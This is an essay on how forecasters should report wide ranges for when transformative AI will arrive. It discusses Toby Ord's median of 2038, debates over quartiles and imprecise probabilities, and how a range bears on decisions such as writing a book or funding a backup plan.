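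People who forecast AI disagree about how to report a wide range. *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that a single year misleads the public, because most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that the event hasn't happened. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the essay, *broad timelines*, one reader proposed giving the median and quartiles, since American colleges already report accepted students' test scores that way. Another thought that three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people. For lay audiences, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out an arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about what readers understand, and "probably" is vague, but two dates with a rough probability for each keep more of the distribution than a median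 does.

### When a wide range is useful

Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years away. Ord argues that anyone who respects the disagreement among experts should have a similarly broad distribution, and that many individual experts already do. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for short timelines, has a median of 2030 for a related milestone and an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050.

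Such a range can still guide decisions. Ord considers whether to write a book that would take about five years to have an effect. The chance that transformative AI arrives before then is about one in five, so if its arrival would make the book worthless, the book's expected value is about 80% of what it would otherwise be. Planning around a single early date would mean dropping the project, while planning around 2038 would mean ignoring the risk. The calculation uses the probability of arrival within five years, which isn't a quartile. Forecasters who know what readers have to decide should therefore report the probability relevant to that decision along with the range.

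Ord also warns that a wide range does not justify picking any date within it. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, a mayor can't ignore the risk, even though it probably won't erupt. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord kept the median of 2038 but would not rule out an arrival within nine months.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. Greenblatt saw a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, and argued that work aimed at early arrival has more effect and remains useful if AI comes late. This dispute is mainly about what to do with the range. Two people with identical distributions can choose different projects if they disagree about how much each project would achieve if AI comes early or late, and a better estimate of the date wouldn't settle that.

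Other critics questioned the distribution itself. One commenter wanted Ord to narrow it to something like Eli Lifland's, but gave reasons for acting soon under any timeline rather than evidence for particular dates, which narrowing would require. A stronger criticism is that Ord's examples of transformative change, such as the ability to take over the world and the permanent unemployment of half the population, could arrive years apart. Some of the distribution's width then comes from a definition that covers several events. Ord replied that a sharper definition would be easier to check but would correspond less closely to the deadline that matters.

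Some people think even a broad distribution is too precise. *what would your preferred state of the timelines discourse be?*, a comment on the AI 2027 timelines model, recommends imprecise probabilities. Under this approach, a forecaster with no reason to prefer a median of 40 to one of 50 should report the whole range of medians from 40 to 50.

Giving equal weight to the three trends for the time-horizon forecast produced an 8% chance of waiting more than four years. A forecaster who refuses to choose weights would report only that this chance is between 0.1% and 20%, and that the median is between 17 and 29 months.

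Suppose a funder will pay for a backup plan only if the chance of a four-year wait is above 5%. Equal weights give 8%, which supports paying, while the imprecise report leaves the question open. That makes the funder's decision harder, but it shows that the 8% depends on weights nobody has justified. Reporting the single distribution together with the results for each trend gives the funder a number to act on and shows how much that number depends on the weights.
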